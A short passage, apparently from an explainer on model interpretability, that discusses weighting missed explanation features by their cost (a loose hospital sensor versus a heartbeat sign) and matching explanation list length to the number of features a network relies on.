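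The example treats all misses as equally harmful, which is rarely true. Missing the loose sensor is worse for a nurse than missing the fifth sign of a fast heartbeat, so a hospital could give each type of feature its own M. The best list length also depends on how many features the network relies on. If this network used only the five top-ranked features, a list of five would be best for both the applicant and the auditor.
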